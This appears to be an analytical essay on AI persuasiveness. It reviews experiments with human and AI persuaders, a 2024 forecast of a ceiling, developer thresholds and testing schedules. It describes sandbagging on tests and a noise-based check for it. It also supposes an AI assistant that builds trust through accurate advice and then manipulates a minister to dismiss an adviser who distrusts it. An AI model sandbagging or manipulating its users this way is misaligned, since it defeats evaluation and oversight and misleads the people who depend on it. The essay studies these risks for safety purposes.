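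Reinforcement learning could make models more persuasive still. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, turned existing records of people persuading each other into training environments, where even small models became significantly more persuasive. As with the simulated jurors, this doesn't establish how much of the gain would carry over to real people.

Progress may be slow, partly because models get very little practice on people. A computer can check a program's answer to a mathematics problem in seconds, but a persuader has to hold a whole conversation and then find out whether the other person changed their mind. However, companies with popular chatbots have records of a huge number of conversations, and in some of them the user concedes the point. Those concessions are a noisy signal of persuasion, but they are easy to collect.

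Choosing among more drafts is a less promising route. Going from 12 drafts to 1,000 would only about double the gain, from 0.63 to 1.25 percentage points for developers' own models.

A model might also deliberately perform badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. One check is to add random noise to the model's parameters. Noise should make a weak model gradually worse, but a sandbagging model may improve at first because the noise disrupts the sandbagging before it damages the skill. Dassanayake and colleagues caution that no existing method gives complete assurance.

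### Volunteers and employees

Most participants in persuasion experiments were paid volunteers who talked to a stranger about a policy or a small bonus. An employee deciding whether to give a model more access has much more to lose, may have had security training, and can ask a colleague, all of which should make the employee harder to persuade. But the employee may also have worked with the model for a year and found it right nearly every time, which could make the employee easier to persuade.

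The volunteers may not represent the general public either. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's advantage over human persuaders was significant in 45 of the 49 subgroups they examined, so it doesn't seem to depend much on age or politics. But they note that people who would never sign up for such conversations may respond differently.

The experiments could therefore overstate a model's influence on a suspicious engineer and understate its influence on a trusting one, and they don't set a safe upper limit for either.

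### The 2024 forecast of a ceiling

A 2024 forecast shows how hard it is to extend a result beyond the conditions that produced it. In their preprint on single messages, Hackenburg and colleagues forecast a ceiling on persuasiveness of about 12 percentage points, but added that a model trained to persuade might exceed it. AI systems had an average effect of 13.9 points across the first two experiments with expert persuaders, or about 12.9 across the first three. Both figures are above 12, but the designs were very different.

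| | Single messages, 2024 | Conversations, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| What people saw | One message of about 200 words | A conversation with a median length of 14 minutes |
| Control group | No message | A neutral chat with an AI system |
| Participants | US adults | UK adults |
| Issues | Ten on which earlier research had shown that people could be persuaded | Ten that elite debaters expected to argue best |
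| Instructions to the model | Write a persuasive message | Persuade by providing information |
| Meaning of the figure | Estimated upper limit | Measured average |

The conversation, the choice of issues and the instructions probably all raised the later figure. The neutral chat may have lowered it slightly.

*Levers* allows a fairer comparison because it also included 200-word messages. Those written by GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 moved opinion by roughly 6 to 7 points, far below 12. The issues and the country still differed from the 2024 experiment, but these results don't contradict the forecast for single messages from models without persuasion training. The later results don't confirm the warning about training either, because the models that averaged 13.9 points had received only instructions.

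The 12-point estimate was also less firm than the word "ceiling" suggests. It appeared in the preprint, before Hackenburg and colleagues had fitted any curve that levels off.

The forecast would have been wrong if applied more broadly. Suppose a regulator had decided in 2024 that AI systems could never shift average opinion by more than 12 points. That assumption would have failed within two years. The experiment behind it was sound, but the limit applied only to messages, and a persuader can switch to conversations.

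### Why persuasion might have a low ceiling

How far a machine can surpass people depends partly on the task. Perfect play at noughts and crosses is easy to learn, so extra intelligence soon stops helping, but in chess it helps a great deal. Some sceptics think persuasion has a fairly low ceiling because success depends so much on timing and the audience. A politician who succeeds in one country and decade would probably fail in another, and a successful salesperson may mainly be good at finding people who want to buy.

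The experiments with human persuaders give this view some support. Within each group of persuaders, skill varied little. Hackenburg and colleagues used a pooled standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points, which implies that a persuader better than about 97% of their peers would move people only 1.4 points more than an average one would. Technique also made little difference. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuader reported relying mainly on stories, the other person's values or open questions instead of facts, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones.

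The AI was no better than the coached debaters when it had to write as slowly and briefly as they did. That is a reason to think its advantage lies in the volume of information it delivers, and people can only read so fast. The AI wrote about 1,900 words in a 14-minute conversation. Someone who reads 240 words a minute would need eight minutes for that. Reading for the full 14 minutes, without typing a word, they could get through about 3,360 words, or 1.77 times as many. Slowing the AI down reduced its claims from 37 to 12 per conversation and its effect by 4.2 points. If the effect depends on the logarithm of the number of claims, then 1.77 times as many claims would add

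$$4.2 \times \frac{\ln 1.77}{\ln (37/12)} \approx 2.1 \text{ percentage points}$$

This is a rough limit on what more text could add in the same amount of time. People might stop taking in new facts well before that point. But the limit doesn't cover what a model could gain by choosing better facts or talking to someone for longer. A tie between the slowed AI and the debaters doesn't prove that both had reached the maximum possible skill.

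Persuasion is also limited because its effects fade. After five to ten months, the human persuaders' effect was no longer distinguishable from zero, and only about a seventh of the AI's remained. If a future model's effects faded at the same rate, it would have to move someone by about 70 points in one conversation to leave a lasting change of 10 points, which is impossible for anyone who starts above 30 on a 100-point scale. To produce a large and lasting change in opinion, a model would therefore have to talk to the person again or make its effects fade less.

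Most people also give a persuader much less than 14 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that exposure to online content varies far more than the persuasiveness of each exposure. Someone trying to influence a whole population may find it easier to double their audience than their skill.

### Experience and vigilance

People have also practised persuasion for a very long time. Jones and Bergen note that advertisers, political campaigns and government influence operations have refined their techniques over the years, so language models might add very little. By contrast, few people have ever had a reason to become good at mathematics, which may leave more room for a machine to surpass them.

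Listeners have had as long to adapt as persuaders have. In an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people are good at working out whom to trust and are, if anything, too hard to influence. He thinks mass persuasion by politicians, advertisers and religious leaders almost never changes public opinion much. The evolutionary reasoning is that listening must benefit listeners on average, or people would have evolved to ignore one another.

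Mercier's case is strongest for broadcasts, where the speaker cannot answer a listener's objections. In a conversation, a model can respond to the specific reason someone gives for doubting it. The usual signs of trustworthiness may also be less reliable with machines. When a stranger writes 600 careful words in reply to a question, the effort suggests they care about the answer, but a model can write as much with almost no effort.

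Hackenburg and colleagues found little sign that participants who talked to AI systems and human persuaders noticed false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with a feeling of having learned a lot, and about as strongly with persuasion. The persuasion result conflicts with the comparison in *Levers*, where extra inaccurate claims were associated with almost no extra persuasion. Neither analysis randomly assigned the false claims, so it remains unclear how well they persuade.

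People might become more wary as they learn what AI systems can do. So far there is little evidence of this, since earlier research found that labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

### What a machine could do that people cannot

Only a limited number of people have ever lived, so there is no particular reason to think the most persuasive of them reached the limit of what is possible. A machine might surpass any individual by combining the strengths of many people. A charming salesman wins over some people and a stern expert wins over others, so a system that could play either part, and match the part to the listener, would win over more people than either.

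The evidence that choosing the right approach for each person matters a great deal is weak so far. If it did, information about the person should help a lot, but in *Levers* it added less than half a percentage point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies on controversial US issues, in which neither customised nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. The result for customised messages agrees with *Levers*, but the result for interaction conflicts with it, since conversation had a clear advantage there. However, these experiments don't rule out a larger benefit from knowing someone well, because a few facts about someone's age, politics and initial opinion reveal much less than a year of their private messages would.

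Stamina is another possible advantage. Dassanayake and colleagues point out that an AI system can keep up a campaign over a long period or across many employees without getting tired. In the experiments, however, tiredness did not explain the humans' lower scores. Human persuaders often held several conversations in a row, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that they did not become less effective. Stamina therefore lets an AI system talk to more people, but it probably doesn't make the system more persuasive with each one.

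Voice might even reduce the AI's lead. The debaters typed about 34 words a minute, and most people can speak more than four times as fast. An AI system speaking at a comfortable 150 words a minute would need nearly 13 minutes to get through the 1,900 words it wrote in the text conversations, which would leave hardly any time for the other person. A familiar or attractive voice could make the AI more persuasive, but the effect would have to be large to offset these changes in speed.

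### Trust that comes from being useful

The experiments are least reassuring about advice from a system that someone already trusts. Jones and Bergen, citing a 2023 paper by Burtell and Woodside, warn that people may seek language models' advice and defer to it as they come to treat the models as assistants, colleagues and even romantic partners.

Imagine a minister whose AI assistant has been right about 98 surprising things in a row. A simple rule for estimating the chance that the next statement is wrong, after $n$ correct ones, is

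$$\frac{1}{n+2}$$

which gives 1%. The rule starts by treating every error rate as equally likely and assumes that each statement is equally likely to be wrong. A manipulative system would break that assumption. If it is honest about everything except the one question it has a stake in, such as whether the minister should dismiss an adviser who distrusts it, the first 98 answers are no evidence about the 99th. But the minister has no way to tell which question that is.

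In this case the model needs almost no rhetorical skill, because one sentence in its usual tone could be enough. Researchers would not detect this from the model's persuasive effect on strangers or from the flattening curve for single messages. Any increase in the model's general usefulness could increase its influence, even if its results in persuasion experiments stayed the same.

Human advisers are a partial precedent. Ministers and executives already depend on experts whose work they can't check and who often exaggerate the importance of their own field. This causes bad decisions, but institutions mostly survive it because decision-makers can consult other advisers who disagree. AI advice could weaken that protection if the same model also drafts another department's briefing and summarises the letters of complaint. The minister would then mistake one source for three that agree. Independent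 models from different developers would restore some of the protection if people consulted them and the models didn't share the same bias.

### Whether a small advantage would be enough

Much of the argument about future models concerns "superpersuasion", the ability of an AI system to talk almost anyone into almost anything. The experiments offer no evidence of that. Even with the AI, about half of the people who initially opposed a policy did not end up supporting it, and most of them had little at stake in these policies.

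But an inability argument needs much more than the absence of superpersuasion. Human fraudsters and spies regularly talk people into handing over money and secrets, so a model that only matched them would still be dangerous in the wrong position. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* found no consistent difference in persuasiveness between models and humans in the studies available in 2025. That finding is evidence against AI being far more persuasive than people, but it is not evidence that AI is unable to persuade.

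Low cost can also make up for a lack of skill. The professional canvassers received £140 an hour, so a ten-minute conversation cost about £23. If an AI conversation cost 5 pence, £1,000 would pay for 43 conversations with a canvasser or 20,000 with the AI. Even if each AI conversation were only a hundredth as persuasive, the AI would have a larger total effect, as long as its operator could find 20,000 people willing to talk.

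A small advantage could also concentrate power. Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways this might happen. Wealthy companies, campaigns and governments might get the best systems first. Or, if everyone had equal access, developers would gain influence by deciding which positions their models argue for. The researchers also see a possible benefit, since cheap persuasion could help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals.

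A small advantage in persuasion matters least when the request is extreme and the person has time to think. The experiments provide no evidence that a model slightly better than a champion debater could get an ordinary employee to do something they recognise as sabotage. The danger is greater when the request looks routine, like approving one more exception to a security rule.

### Thresholds set by developers and regulators

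Google DeepMind has a capability threshold for harmful manipulation. It reported that Gemini 3 Pro manipulated more often than earlier models, but found no evidence that this made the model more effective.

That result would be a weak inability argument, because "no evidence of an increase" compares two models, while an inability argument requires a low absolute success rate. The burden of proof is also reversed, since the developer must show that success is rare. A small, noisy experiment makes that harder to show with 99% confidence, but makes it easier to report no clear increase. A developer that relies on inability should therefore report the highest success rate compatible with its data.

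In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories tracked under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks. It said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behavior and customer use. This approach doesn't depend on persuasive skill having a ceiling. It could work fairly well against a campaign that misuses ChatGPT, because OpenAI can close the account. It is less suited to a model that manipulates people without being asked, where the developer would need to know how much harm the model could do before anyone noticed.

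The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires developers who sign its safety chapter to assess their most advanced models for four systemic risks, including harmful manipulation. The other three are cyberattacks, loss of human control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A developer that signed must therefore assess persuasion even if it no longer tracks it under its own policy.

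### How often to repeat a test

A test result stays useful until the model's skill could have grown by more than the buffer the developer left. Suppose the buffer is 3 percentage points. If models improved only because compute grew fivefold each year, they would gain about 1.1 points a year, and the result would stay useful for nearly three years. If they improved as fast as GPT-4o did between August 2024 and March 2025, when it gained 3.5 points, the result would stay useful for less than seven months. The information prompt immediately added 5.0 points to GPT-4.5, which is more than the whole buffer.

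No fixed testing schedule protects against the last kind of change. A developer would do better to repeat the test whenever it releases a model with new post-training, researchers publish a more persuasive method, or the product gains a feature such as long-term memory or voice. An older model would also need retesting if the new method worked on it.

Frequent testing is affordable for short conversations about policy, since paying participants for 1,000 conversations of 14 minutes costs about £2,800. The expert-persuader experiments, with roughly 1,000 conversations in each human group and more with AI, measured the gap to within about 1.5 points either way. A comparison of two models with 1,000 conversations each would be somewhat less precise, but could probably still detect a change that used up a 3-point buffer.

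Tests of lasting influence are much slower. Hackenburg and colleagues began their first experiment in October 2025 and contacted participants again in September 2026. A test of whether people come to defer to an assistant would also have to run for months, and by the time it finished, the developer would probably have replaced the model.
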